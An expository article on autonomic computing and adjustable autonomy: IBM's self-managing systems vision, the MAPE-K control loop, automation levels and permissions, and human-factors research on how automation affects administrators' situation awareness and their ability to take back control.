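# Adjustable autonomy in autonomic computing: why self-managing systems need control that can be granted and withdrawn

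## What are autonomic computing and adjustable autonomy?

Autonomic computing is the design of computer systems that manage themselves under goals that administrators set. Administrators are the people who keep computer systems running, for example by installing databases, monitoring disks and responding to failures at night. Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, introduced the term in a keynote speech at Harvard in March 2001, and IBM followed in October with a manifesto about the growing complexity of computer systems. Horn took the word from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. IBM wanted computers to handle their own upkeep in a similar way.

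Adjustable autonomy is the ability to change, while a system is running, which decisions it makes alone and which belong to a person or another program. The idea comes from research on robots and software agents (programs that pursue goals on someone's behalf). A system with a fixed division of labour lacks adjustable autonomy, even if the system is capable and the division was carefully chosen. The idea becomes relevant to autonomic computing when someone asks what a self-managing system may do without permission.

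### The autonomic manager's loop

IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, describe a self-managing system as a collection of autonomic elements, each with two parts. The managed element is the resource that does the ordinary work, such as a server, printer, database or network, and is much the same as in a non-autonomic system. The autonomic manager is the software that monitors and controls this resource. Kephart and Chess expected designers to add autonomic managers to existing resources gradually.

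The manager works in a loop usually called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge (Huebscher and McCann, 2008, *A survey of Autonomic Computing*). A database running out of storage is a good example, partly because the failure is ordinary. *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (Ganek and Corbi, 2003) cites a survey with 1,867 respondents in which a lack of disk space was among the most common causes of database outages.

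Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a database on a 500-gigabyte volume (a portion of storage that the database treats as a single disk). At eight in the morning the database fills 450 gigabytes and is growing by 5 gigabytes an hour. The administrator has given the autonomic manager a policy, which is a stated goal, rule or limit that governs what the manager may or must do. This policy requires enough free space for the next 24 hours of growth.

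The first step is monitoring, which *The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004), a set of slides from IBM, defines as collecting details from the system and organizing them into situations that need analysis. The details arrive through sensors, either when the manager requests a reading or when the resource sends one unprompted. Here the manager might check the free space every minute, while the database sends its own warning when the volume is 90 percent full. The manager reduces hundreds of readings to one symptom, a volume that has 50 gigabytes left and is filling at a steady rate.

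The analysis step determines whether the situation calls for a change. At 5 gigabytes an hour, 50 gigabytes will last ten hours, so the volume will be full at six in the evening. The policy requires 24 hours, so a change is needed. The same readings might call for no change if a scheduled job were going to clear 100 gigabytes at noon, because the database would then have 130 gigabytes free, or 26 hours of growth.

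In the planning step, the manager creates a plan or selects an existing one. It could request another 100 gigabytes from the storage array, a cabinet of disks that serves many machines. It could also compress old tables or delete old transaction logs, the files in which the database records every change. Suppose it requests the extra storage. The volume would then have 150 gigabytes free, enough for 30 hours.

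Execution carries out the plan through effectors, the commands and interfaces that change a resource. The loop then starts again, and the next readings show whether the free space went up.

All four steps draw on shared knowledge. Huebscher and McCann note that this knowledge is often a model of how the managed element is built. For the shop, it would include the database's growth over past months, the schedule of clean-up jobs, the location of each volume and the policy. A mistake in it can cause errors in every later step. If the schedule still lists a noon job that somebody cancelled last week, the analysis will find no problem and the database will stop at six.

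Telford's slides contain nearly the same case. A database needs more table space and requests it from a storage array, which reallocates storage and moves the data. The array has its own autonomic manager, and in Kephart and Chess's design an element provides a service only if doing so fits its own goals. The array's manager might refuse the request because the 100 gigabytes are already reserved for a payroll system, and the database's manager would then need another plan. So several pieces of software share control over the shop's storage before any person gets involved.

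Huebscher and McCann report some debate about which systems count as autonomic, since databases have long had query optimizers, which work out the fastest way to fetch data, and networks have long had routing software. They write that researchers were starting to reserve the term for systems whose decisions change with current conditions, and increasingly for systems that manage themselves in more than one way. A script that adds 100 gigabytes of storage every Monday would not qualify, because it does the same thing whatever the conditions.

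### Four kinds of self-management

IBM listed four such ways. Self-configuration means a system sets itself up from a description of the desired result, without step-by-step instructions. If the shop installs a second database server, the server registers itself and its capabilities, and the other components adapt to it.

Self-optimization is the continual search for better performance or lower cost. Kephart and Chess point out that a database such as Oracle or DB2 may have hundreds of settings, which few people know how to tune. A self-optimizing database would experiment with these settings and keep the values that worked.

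Self-healing covers the detection, diagnosis and repair of faults. If a bad update made the shop's database write every log entry twice, the system would trace the log's sudden growth to the update, look for a known patch, install it and test again. Kephart and Chess still involve a person when no patch exists, by having the system alert a human programmer. Huebscher and McCann add that the repair should do no further harm, such as introducing new bugs or losing vital settings.

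The last kind, self-protection, defends a system against attacks and against failures that spread from one component to the next. Kephart and Chess also expected systems to act on early warnings, before the damage starts. Huebscher and McCann extend the idea to mistakes by well-meaning users, such as deleting an important file.

The storage shortage doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. Adding space looks like optimization if the shop has had a good month, and like healing if a faulty update is filling the disk. If an attacker is flooding the database with junk orders, the problem is protection, and extra space would only give the attacker more room. Kephart and Chess expected the four kinds to start as separate products and later merge into a general capacity for self-maintenance. White, Hanson and colleagues, also at IBM, likewise treat them as properties of the whole system that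 good design patterns should produce. They tried out many of their ideas in two prototypes.

### "Autonomic" and "autonomous"

Fink and Frincke (2007), in *Autonomic Computing*, argue that IBM's vision went beyond what the word "autonomic" means. They take "autonomic" to mean that normal operations continue without interruption or anyone's intervention, as a heartbeat does. "Autonomous" also implies having needs of one's own and the freedom to act on them. In their view, a system that seeks out new software and negotiates service agreements with other companies' systems is autonomous.

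Their examples involve money. Every day, they write, millions of people let eBay's auction software commit their funds up to a limit they have set in advance, and whoever wins the auction has to pay. They then imagine a system that negotiates with an internet provider over the bandwidth for a company's online shop. Its policy is to spend as little as possible while covering the peak traffic predicted from the past seven days. The system commits the company to a larger bill when visits surge and reduces the service when they fall. Because the policy ignores holidays, the system may reduce the service just before the busiest week of the year.

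The line between the two words is less sharp than Fink and Frincke make it sound, because an autonomic manager runs the same loop whether it is extending a volume or signing a contract. The difference they point to is how much independence people give the system and who answers for the result. When the shop's database runs short of space, the manager can fix the shortage with disks the shop already owns or with storage rented from an outside provider, and the database works the same either way. Using the shop's own disks keeps normal operations going, and "autonomic" seems the right word for that. Renting storage also spends the shop's money and binds the shop to an agreement.

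Fink and Frincke also insist that a person will bear the consequences when a decision goes wrong, whatever the software did. That person will want to see what the system is doing and be able to intervene, but won't want to intervene in every decision, because then the system would be pointless.

### What a system can do and what it may do

Researchers who study teamwork between people and machines distinguish two ordinary meanings of "autonomy". The first is self-sufficiency, the degree to which something can take care of itself. People usually mean this when they talk about robots, and it depends on the task. A robot that can find its way around an office may be unable to navigate a street. The second is self-directedness, or freedom from outside constraints, which means that a machine is allowed to choose how it does its job.

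The two kinds of autonomy, ability and permission, can exist separately. The shop's autonomic manager may be able to delete old transaction logs but lack permission to do so. It is more dangerous for a manager to have permission to delete any file older than 30 days but no way to recognize the records that the shop must keep for the tax office. Better software can improve a manager's abilities, while people grant its permissions and can change them in a moment without affecting those abilities.

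In the broad sense, adjustable autonomy concerns this second kind, in which somebody or something changes how much freedom a system has while it is working. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) defines the term more narrowly, as entities varying *their own* autonomy by transferring control over decisions to other entities in key situations. Usually a software agent hands a decision to a human user. Passing a decision from one party to another, in either direction, is called a transfer of control.

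Scerri and colleagues formalize the problem. An agent has a role in a joint activity, and the role requires a decision, *d*. Each entity in a set *E* = {*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ} can make *d*, and the set typically includes the agent itself. Constraints tie the agent's role to the roles of others, for instance by requiring two tasks to happen at the same time or in a certain order. The agent can transfer control of *d* to a member of *E* or request a change in the constraints. Its task is to choose the actions that give the team the highest expected benefit.

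In the shop, *d* might be the choice of how to fix the full disk, and *E* might contain the autonomic manager and two administrators. The most pressing constraint is that the choice must be made before six in the evening, which transferring the decision does not guarantee. Scerri and colleagues stress that an agent that hands over a decision generally cannot know when the answer will come or how good it will be, and if it sent the request by email, it may not even know whether the person read it.

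So they plan sequences of transfers, which they call transfer-of-control strategies. In the ADH strategy, the agent first tries to make the decision itself (A). If it cannot decide in time, it changes the arrangements with its partners, usually to gain time (D), and then hands the decision to a human (H). The shop's manager might try to find a remedy, get no response from the storage array, postpone a large import of catalogue data so that the disk fills more slowly, and then page an administrator.

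The two definitions differ over who does the adjusting. An autonomic manager that never hands over control, but that an administrator can restrict at any time, has adjustable autonomy under the broad definition but not the narrow one. Experience with Electric Elves suggests that people want both kinds of adjustment. Scerri and colleagues tested their approach in this set of software assistants, which helped a research group at the University of Southern California with its daily business for more than six months. The assistants decided when to hand over control, but users sometimes wanted a say too, for example to make sure that a certain decision always came to them. The researchers then added constraints that let users forbid or require particular actions.

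Electric Elves also shows that autonomy applies to individual decisions. The researchers applied their method to four decisions: whether a user would reach a meeting on time, whether to close an auction for a task, whether a user was willing to take on a task, and what, if anything, to order for lunch. An assistant could make one of these decisions itself and hand over another. The shop's autonomic manager might have a similar mix of powers.

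| Decision | Can the manager do it? | May it do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Add space from disks that the shop owns | Yes | Yes |
| Rent storage from an outside provider | Yes | Up to a monthly limit |
| Delete old transaction logs | Yes | No, an administrator must approve |
| Judge which records the tax office may want | No | No |

The actions in the first and third rows take about the same skill, since each needs only a few commands. Only the permission differs, and one reason is that the shop can take back disk space later but cannot recover a deleted log unless someone kept a copy. For deletion, the manager therefore works in approval mode, where it proposes the action and waits for a person to accept it.

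These arrangements can change. Before a holiday weekend, with the storage array nearly full, the administrator might let the manager delete logs from the test servers without approval until Monday morning, but still require approval for the orders database. The permission then ends, even though the manager is as capable as it was on Friday. A single grade between manual and fully automatic would average over all these decisions, so it wouldn't show whether the manager could delete the order logs without approval.

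## Why did IBM want systems to manage themselves, and what control did it leave to people?

IBM argued that computer systems were becoming too complex for the people who maintained them. Horn (2001), in *IBM's Perspective on the State of Information Technology*, described operating environments with more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers. Companies were connecting such systems to one another and to the internet, which made them harder to manage and the causes of failures harder to find.

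Horn also expected a shortage of IT workers. American employers had hundreds of thousands of unfilled IT jobs, and he thought demand for skilled workers would more than double in six years. He cited some estimates that supporting a billion internet users would take over 200 million IT workers. As a precedent for automation, he pointed to AT&T, which introduced automatic switching in the 1920s and could then keep expanding its telephone network without a matching growth in switchboard operators.

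In Horn's view, hiring more people wouldn't have solved the problem, because some decisions have to be made faster than people can make them. A single server may have hundreds of possible configurations, and a company with thousands of servers may need to reconfigure them within minutes or even seconds. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess add that designers can no longer foresee how all the parts of a system will interact, so more decisions have to be made while the system is running.

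Fox, in *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, gives a version of the speed argument that is easy to check. Availability, the fraction of time a system works, is

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR),

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. The best availability anyone has achieved in practice, he writes, is the 99.999 percent of the US public telephone system, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. An administrator who needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and find a fault would use up three years' allowance in one night. Fox concludes that such availability is impossible if people must take part in every operational decision. The word "every" matters here. The shop's database volume, which had ten hours left before it filled up, gave the autonomic manager plenty of time to ask someone.

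Horn left people to set business policy, for instance on security, and to deal with whatever the system couldn't handle. The system would work out the details of the policy. He imagined a hosting company that automates over 95 percent of its system administration and keeps its administrators for exceptional problems. Human experts would write the first rules for repairs, but the systems would later discover new ones on their own.

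In this account, the system decides when it needs a person. Horn compares it to the organs of the body, which look after themselves and "escalate" a problem only when they need help. He says much less about an administrator who wants to step in when the system hasn't asked. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who led a related project in IBM's server group, put it more bluntly in a quotation given by Ganek and Corbi, describing technology that gets more computing power when it needs it and "doesn't keep looking for human beings to step in".

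### The figures behind the case

Ganek and Corbi also wrote that operator error caused about 40 percent of outages and that companies spent a third to a half of their IT budgets on preventing crashes or recovering from them. Both figures come from Recovery-Oriented Computing, a joint Stanford and Berkeley project on which Fox worked.

For the 40 percent, they cite a keynote speech that David Patterson of Berkeley gave in January 2002. One of his slides, *ROC Part I*, cites HP's laboratories, which had named human error as the top cause of failures; Oracle, which had blamed it for half of database failures; and Jim Gray, who had traced 42 percent of failures at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, to administrators. IBM's figure is probably Gray's, rounded down, which would date it to 1986. But in his 1989 study, Gray attributed only 15 percent of outages to operations and 55 percent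 to software, according to *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003).

Other studies that they review give higher numbers. Human error caused more than half of the failure incidents in the US telephone network over a two-year period, and system management caused slightly more than half of the crashes on VAX computers in 1993. So 40 percent is a reasonable middle value, but the share varies a lot with the system and with how the researcher assigns blame. Gray blamed the last component to fail in a chain, while Oppenheimer and colleagues blamed the first.

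The budget figure is weaker. Ganek and Corbi attribute it to a technical report from the Berkeley project and don't explain who made the estimate or how. *Recovery Oriented Computing*, a paper with nearly the same title as that report, claims only in its abstract that dealing with failures is a large portion of system administration. That claim is vaguer and concerns a smaller sum, since an IT budget also pays for hardware, licences and programmers.

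Some of the other numbers came from companies with something to sell. An executive at Fujitsu Softek, which made storage management software, claimed that every dollar spent on storage requires nine more to manage it. The claim that administration makes up 60 to 75 percent of the cost of owning a database came from an analyst firm's report on IBM's own database tools. The figures show that upkeep was expensive, but they don't measure how much of the expense self-management would remove.

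### Would fewer people mean fewer outages?

If people cause 40 percent of outages, taking people out of the work seems likely to prevent many of them. Oppenheimer and colleagues had better evidence than IBM on what causes outages. They read the problem reports of three large, unnamed internet services: a portal, a company that hosted content, and a service whose users mostly read data. At the first two, operator error was the largest single cause of failures that users could notice. At the third, network problems caused 76 percent of these failures.

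However, hardware and software caused most of the component failures. The portal recorded 296 component failures in seven months, of which only 40 became service failures. The content host recorded 205 in three months, of which 56 became service failures. The services kept spare machines, so when one broke, another took over and users noticed nothing. Operator errors still caused service failures because they tended to affect configuration or content files that all or much of the service depended on, and a spare machine doesn't help if it reads the same wrong setting.

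An autonomic manager would write to the same files. If it set a wrong value, the error would spread as far as an administrator's, and the spare machines wouldn't compensate for it either. Replacing the administrator therefore reduces outages only if the software makes fewer such errors, or if something catches them before they spread.

The timing of the errors also fits badly with IBM's explanation, in which Ganek and Corbi blamed complexity and the pressure to decide within seconds. Most of the operator errors that Oppenheimer and colleagues found happened during normal maintenance, such as adding servers or installing new software, and only a minority happened while someone was fixing another problem. At all three services, more than half of the operator errors that led to service failures were wrong configurations. These findings are a good argument for self-configuration, but a weaker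 one for letting systems handle emergencies.

Calling a failure "operator error" can also hide what went wrong. The content host kept its database of problem reports on one machine and copied it every night to a second. Tape backups hadn't run for a year and a half, but the staff considered fixing them a low priority because the second copy existed. One evening, after the disk with the main copy failed, an operator wiped and reinstalled the second machine, unaware that it now held the only copy. The researchers count both the neglected backup and the wipe as understandable operator errors. A script that reinstalled the machine on a schedule would have destroyed the same data.

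Problem reports also leave out the outages that people prevent. In another case, a software upgrade at the portal made its email system send badly formatted queries to a database. The queries failed, the software kept retrying them, and the retries overloaded the database until every service that used it went down. The repair was a rollback (a return to the state before the change) and a reboot. An estimate of what would happen without administrators would have to count cases like this one too.

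Bianchini, Martin and colleagues (2005) argue in *Human-Aware Computer System Design* that people will always remain involved, however successful autonomic computing becomes, because someone will have to set policies, deal with unexpected failures, and upgrade software and hardware. They offer no data for this, and the list could shrink, since Kephart and Chess had already imagined systems that find and install their own upgrades. Setting policy seems the hardest job to remove, because a system that chose its own goals would no longer be managing itself on an administrator's behalf.

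As long as people help run a system, they will make mistakes. Bianchini and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to carry out 43 maintenance and repair tasks on an auction website, and observed 42 mistakes, 19 of which slowed the service down. Professionals would probably do better, since 14 of the volunteers were graduate students with limited experience of running such services, and the only special tool they had was a display of the site's throughput. But the 51 database administrators surveyed by the same group attributed roughly 80 percent of database administration problems wholly or partly to administrators' mistakes.

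Their remedy was to test a change before it reached users. The administrator changes a component while it is offline, and the system then runs it in isolation and compares its behaviour with that of a similar, unchanged component. If their behaviour differs, the system warns the administrator. A prototype caught 66 percent of the mistakes from the experiment. The method works less well when a change is meant to introduce new behaviour, because there is no correct example to compare it with. It would also work on changes made by an autonomic manager.

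The project behind IBM's figures also drew a different lesson from them. Fox explains that it treated hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as facts to cope with, and concentrated on faster recovery. By the formula above, a system that fails once every 1,000 hours and needs an hour to recover is available 99.9 percent of the time. If recovery takes six minutes instead, availability rises to 99.99 percent, the same gain as making failures ten times rarer. The calculation is the same whether a person or a program caused the failure.

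### IBM's five levels

IBM proposed reducing people's role in operations gradually. Ganek and Corbi describe five levels through which a company would progress, which differ most clearly in who makes the decisions.

| Level | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Its ordinary work | Everything, for each part of the system separately |
| Managed | Collects data from many systems on a few screens | What the data mean and what to do |
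| Predictive | Finds patterns and recommends actions | Whether to approve and start an action |
| Adaptive | Chooses actions and carries them out | What level of service to aim for |
| Autonomic | Runs operations under business policies | What the business wants |

At the basic level, the shop's administrator would have to log in to the database server to discover that its disk was filling up. At the managed level, a screen would show the shrinking disk space next to the state of every other machine, and the administrator would work out that the disk would be full at six. At the predictive level, software would do that calculation and recommend adding 100 gigabytes. At the adaptive level, it would add the space itself because the shop had promised its customers a working website.

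The largest change in control comes between the predictive and adaptive levels, when software starts to act without waiting for approval. In the last step, from adaptive to fully autonomic, people stop giving the system technical targets, such as a response time, and instead give it business goals from which it has to derive those targets.

Kephart and Chess describe a similar path without numbering the steps. Automated functions first collect information, then advise, and then make and carry out lower-level decisions as the technology improves and "our faith in them grows". Ganek and Corbi likewise expected people to become comfortable with a system's advice before they let it act. The advisory stage therefore works as a trial period, in which administrators can compare the software's recommendations with their own decisions. Neither paper specifies how many good recommendations would be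 enough to let the software act. Kephart and Chess do suggest testing a new autonomic element by running it alongside an established one that people already trust.

### What the ladder leaves out

Ganek and Corbi describe how a company moves up IBM's levels of automation, but not how it would take back control from software that had started to make bad decisions.

Kephart and Chess describe how a system could undo a software upgrade. In their example, an accounting system installs an upgrade with five new modules. Within minutes, tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system returns to the old version. Another program then uses log files and the connections between modules to identify which one caused the fault, and sends a report to a developer. The rollback restores the old software, but the system still decides when to install the next upgrade. After a third failed upgrade,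 an administrator might reasonably want it to go back to recommending upgrades and waiting for an answer.

Returning to a lower level of automation may also get harder with time. Ganek and Corbi list less dependence on deep technical skills as a benefit of the predictive level, and they expect IT staff at the higher levels to know more about costs and business analysis. A company that let its database specialists go as it automated would lack their skills if it later returned to a lower level.

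The ladder also grades a whole organization, although a company may want different levels for different decisions. For example, the shop's autonomic manager is at the adaptive level when it adds disk space and at the predictive level when it proposes to delete transaction logs.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, had already proposed a finer scale with ten degrees of automation. At the lowest, the computer offers no help. In the middle, it suggests an action, carries one out if a person approves, or gives the person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out. Higher up, it acts and then informs the person, either always or only when asked. At the highest, it ignores the person.

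IBM's predictive level corresponds to suggestion and approval, but none of IBM's levels corresponds to the time-limited veto. The levels also don't distinguish software that reports its actions from software that acts silently. In an example from Ganek and Corbi, a web server keeps freezing, and the software corrects the memory settings and sends the administrator a report. Without the report, the system would be on the same level, but the administrator would know much less.

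In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four tasks: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each task could have its own degree of automation, which could change during operation. The four tasks resemble the steps of the autonomic manager's loop. A company could therefore fully automate the monitoring and analysis of its database and still leave the choice of action to a person.

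TM Forum, an association of telecommunications companies, makes a similar division in its levels for autonomous networks, which run from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). It considers separately whether people or systems carry out actions, monitor the network, analyse it, make decisions and set the goals. Below level 5, a rating applies to selected situations, so a network could have a high level for repairing faults and a low one for planning new equipment. This fixes one of the omissions in IBM's ladder. But the scale still measures progress towards full autonomy, so a company that moved a task from level 4 to level 3 for good reasons would appear to have gone backwards.

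### When the stated goal is wrong

Kephart and Chess, both IBM researchers, expected autonomic systems to greatly reduce human errors but also to magnify the consequences of any error people make in specifying goals. An error in a policy can do more harm than a command mistyped on one server, because it affects every decision that follows from the policy. Such errors are also hard to trace, because the policy acts on the system only indirectly.

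Fink and Frincke's bandwidth-buying system uses only the past seven days of traffic and doesn't account for holidays. Suppose an online shop's busiest hour normally needs 100 megabits per second, but only 80 in the quiet week before the holiday sales. The system buys 80. On the first day of the sales the shop needs 300, and many customers can't load the page. The system buys 300 only after it has recorded that day's peak. When the sales end, the peak stays in the seven-day record, so the shop pays for 300 megabits per second for about another week.

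An administrator who bought bandwidth by hand under the same rule might make the same mistake, but could check the calendar first. The software applies the rule at every purchase. If a retail chain used this policy for 40 online shops, all 40 would slow down on the same morning. Investigators would find that the software had followed the policy exactly.

Kephart and Chess propose two protections. First, they want to make goals easier to state correctly, with help from psychologists, so that administrators face neither too many questions nor too few options. Second, they want the system to check the goals it receives and resist any that are inconsistent, implausible, dangerous or impossible with the available resources. These checks would catch a policy that demanded 300 megabits for the price of 80. They would probably miss the holiday problem, because that policy is consistent, cheap and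 sensible for most of the year. Kephart and Chess also warn that an attacker who altered a high-level policy would gain much more leverage than in an ordinary system, and a well-chosen false policy might look as sensible as the holiday one.

At IBM's autonomic level, an administrator who spotted the holiday problem could change the objectives. That works if the administrator knows enough to set the new policy, such as how much traffic to expect. It would be easier to take back the purchasing decision for two weeks, or to require approval for any reduction, because the administrator would only need to suspect that the rule was about to fail.

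### How far the vision had come

In 2003 Ganek and Corbi called the basic level the starting point for most IT organizations. In 2010 Simon Dobson, Roy Sterritt and colleagues reviewed the field in *Fulfilling the Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They credited researchers with many impressive achievements but judged the original vision unfulfilled, and they called for a comprehensive approach to engineering whole systems. Horn had warned in 2001 that self-managing components would bring little benefit if the systems around them stayed unmanageable, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to optimize all the layers of a computer system together.

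## What do administrators lose when a system manages itself?

To find out how self-management would affect administrators, researchers at IBM first watched them work without it. *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, 2004) describes their visits to large computer service centres in the United States. Each visit lasted three to five days. Two researchers usually followed one administrator a day, one taking notes and asking occasional questions while the other filmed. They collected nearly 200 hours of video of people looking after databases and websites.

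### Rehearsal, awareness and interruptions

The administrators did much of their work before changing anything. They could take production systems (the ones customers use) out of service only during short maintenance windows, so they might spend a week preparing to run a handful of commands. At one site, they tried a database change on three practice systems first: an empty one for free experimentation, one with sample data, and an exact replica of the production server.

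The researchers watched a database administrator, Christine, prepare to move some tables to a new file system, which she had never done before. A colleague, Mike, sat beside her with notes and scripts from the last time he had done it. They edited the scripts by hand to change the server names for each practice system, and in one of these edits they lost a semicolon. In the final rehearsal the script failed. They stopped it, but several of its commands had already run.

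Christine and Mike thought the script had created a faulty table and tried to delete it. No such table existed, so the database returned error messages, which made them think they had mistyped the delete command. They looked up the documentation and tried many other commands before they realized their mistake. Returning the system to its starting point took over an hour.

No customer could have noticed the mistake, because this was a rehearsal. A program that moved the tables by itself wouldn't have left out the semicolon, but Christine would have missed out on practice at solving problems, which Barrett and colleagues count among the benefits of rehearsing.

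During that hour, Christine and Mike lacked situation awareness, which means knowing what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The researchers also saw staff spend hours on a misconfigured firewall that blocked traffic between two servers, because each component had its own management screen and nobody could see the whole arrangement. A simple drawing of it would have made the fault obvious. Another fault took a long time to trace because a customer had changed a product without telling the administrator. Administrators normally worked with incomplete knowledge, and one said "we are lost" if running a system requires understanding all of it.

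The administrators rarely watched screens. They mostly reacted to failures, though a few had written scripts that checked their servers or databases and sent an alert when something went wrong. Those few had already handed the monitoring to software, but they had written it themselves and knew what it checked.

They also did several things at once. One administrator started the wrong type of backup because she was discussing a related topic while she worked. Another, during a lull in a critical task, asked a colleague to do a small job on a test system from another office, for fear of typing a command into the wrong window. One group joked about a standing award for whoever had last made that mistake.

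Troubleshooting often took administrators away from the system that had failed. To repair a web server, one administrator first had to find the person who controlled access to the machine and persuade her to let him in. Such diversions took about 25 percent of the time in three troubleshooting episodes. That sample is too small for a general estimate, but it shows a kind of work that would be hard to hand over to an autonomic manager, since part of it is persuading people.

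### What the study predicted

Barrett and colleagues studied current working practices, so what they wrote about autonomic systems was prediction. They expected trouble in all three areas.

They thought rehearsal would matter more for autonomic systems than for conventional ones. People who run conventional systems mistype commands, skip steps and misread responses. With an autonomic system, the person and the software can also interpret a policy differently. And because an autonomic manager may reconfigure many components at once, even a correct change could have effects nobody foresaw. The prediction seems sound, since the bandwidth policy that ignored holidays involved just such a mismatch between what a person meant and what the software did.

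They also expected administrators' situation awareness to decline, because people who trust a system stop paying attention and designers tend to hide details that seem irrelevant. They wanted systems that let a person find any detail quickly when something goes wrong, along with test copies and quick ways to undo changes. They didn't want administrators to keep a constant watch, since that would defeat the purpose of automation.

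The prediction about interruptions is the least certain. Barrett and colleagues thought that one administrator would look after networks, storage and databases together, with autonomic managers that manage other managers, and would get lost more easily when interrupted. They may be right, but an administrator who could see all these parts might also have spotted the firewall problem in minutes.

### Why emergencies get harder

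Concern about situation awareness predates autonomic computing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Those people usually have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both.

Even a highly motivated person, she writes, can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

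To take over from a self-managing system, people need to understand how it behaves and know its present state. They learn how it behaves by acting and seeing the results, and they recall this knowledge more easily if they use it often. Some plant operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what state the plant was in. Someone called in by an alarm has to act without that knowledge. The situation is also likely to be unusual, so it demands more skill than routine work.

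Administrators seem to depend heavily on knowledge gained from hands-on experience. For *A Survey of System Administrator Mental Models and Situation Awareness*, Hrebec and Stiber posted a questionnaire to internet newsgroups in May 2000 and received 54 replies. Respondents rated their understanding of their own systems at 77 percent on average. They credited 49 percent of what they knew to hands-on experience and only 13 percent to formal education and training combined. Those who credited more to experience tended to feel they knew more, although the correlation was modest (0.35) and Hrebec and Stiber admit that it might reflect self-congratulation.

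The respondents chose to take part and rated themselves, so the percentages don't measure competence. But if they are even roughly right, a system that takes over the hands-on work also takes away the main way administrators learn. Hrebec and Stiber compare a driver with an attentive passenger. If the car in front skids and the passenger suddenly gets the wheel, the passenger will probably do worse than the driver would have.

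Haubert's *Threats of Human Error in a High-Performance Storage System* uses backups to show what administrators lose when a system manages itself. An administrator who runs backups by hand starts the copy, reads the log, and puts the tape where it belongs. The work is dull and mistakes are common, but the administrator learns what normal messages look like and notices when something is odd, even without an explicit error.

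An administrator loses none of this knowledge by using a simple script that asks for the file locations and then runs the commands, but loses some of it if the script also reads the log. Haubert considers it quite dangerous for a system to run backups on a schedule and at most report errors, because many failed backups look like successful ones. The tape may have recorded nothing, or the software may have lacked permission to copy certain files, and nobody finds out until someone needs the data. Haubert reached these conclusions by analysing the task and didn't measure the effect on administrators, so how much they actually lose remains an open question.

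Bainbridge points out that automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a faulty update makes the shop's database write every log entry twice, so that it grows by 10 gigabytes an hour instead of 5. The autonomic manager keeps adding space from the storage array, which has 960 gigabytes to spare. For four days the website works and nobody has a reason to look. Then the array runs out, and the administrator has to trace the problem to an update made four days earlier, with no spare storage to keep the database running in the meantime. Without the manager, the disk would have filled up on the first day.

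Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator. The shop's administrator could, for example, extend the database volume by hand once a month. Bainbridge adds that the most successful automated systems may require the most operator training, because they rarely give operators practice.

Training can fall short too. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to training and procedures. Bainbridge had already noticed one case, in which companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover what has happened.

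### What experiments have found

In a 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies human experts' rules. When the program failed, people took longer to decide, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined this experiment with 17 others, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. It expressed the results as rank correlations between the degree of automation and each outcome. A correlation of +1 means that the outcome always rose with more automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

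| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation helped while it was working but made things worse when it stopped. The results for workload and situation awareness were of borderline statistical significance. The correlations also measure only how consistent an effect was, not how large, so −0.34 could represent a delay of two seconds or ten minutes.

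The individual experiments disagreed about situation awareness. In the 1995 experiment, more automation went with worse awareness and worse performance after the breakdown (a correlation of −0.84 for both). In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested ways of sharing a control task between a person and a computer, more automation went with better awareness (+0.60) and a heavier workload (+0.80).

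The harm appeared to be greatest when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. Among experiments where it did, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although only two of them seem to have measured it. On IBM's ladder, software at the predictive level already recommends actions for people to approve. If the finding holds, administrators might therefore start to handle breakdowns less well one level before the software acts on its own.

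In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these findings apply to complex work. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only two tested professionals at their own trade. With air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no consistent effect on any measure. Airline pilots performed better with more automation, but nobody measured how they coped with a breakdown. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear operators used procedures automated to four different degrees. Routine performance and workload showed no consistent change, and situation awareness improved as automation increased.

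This is a serious objection to applying the averages to skilled staff, but it doesn't show that skilled staff are unaffected. Only one of the four experiments without students, the one with controllers, measured performance after a breakdown.

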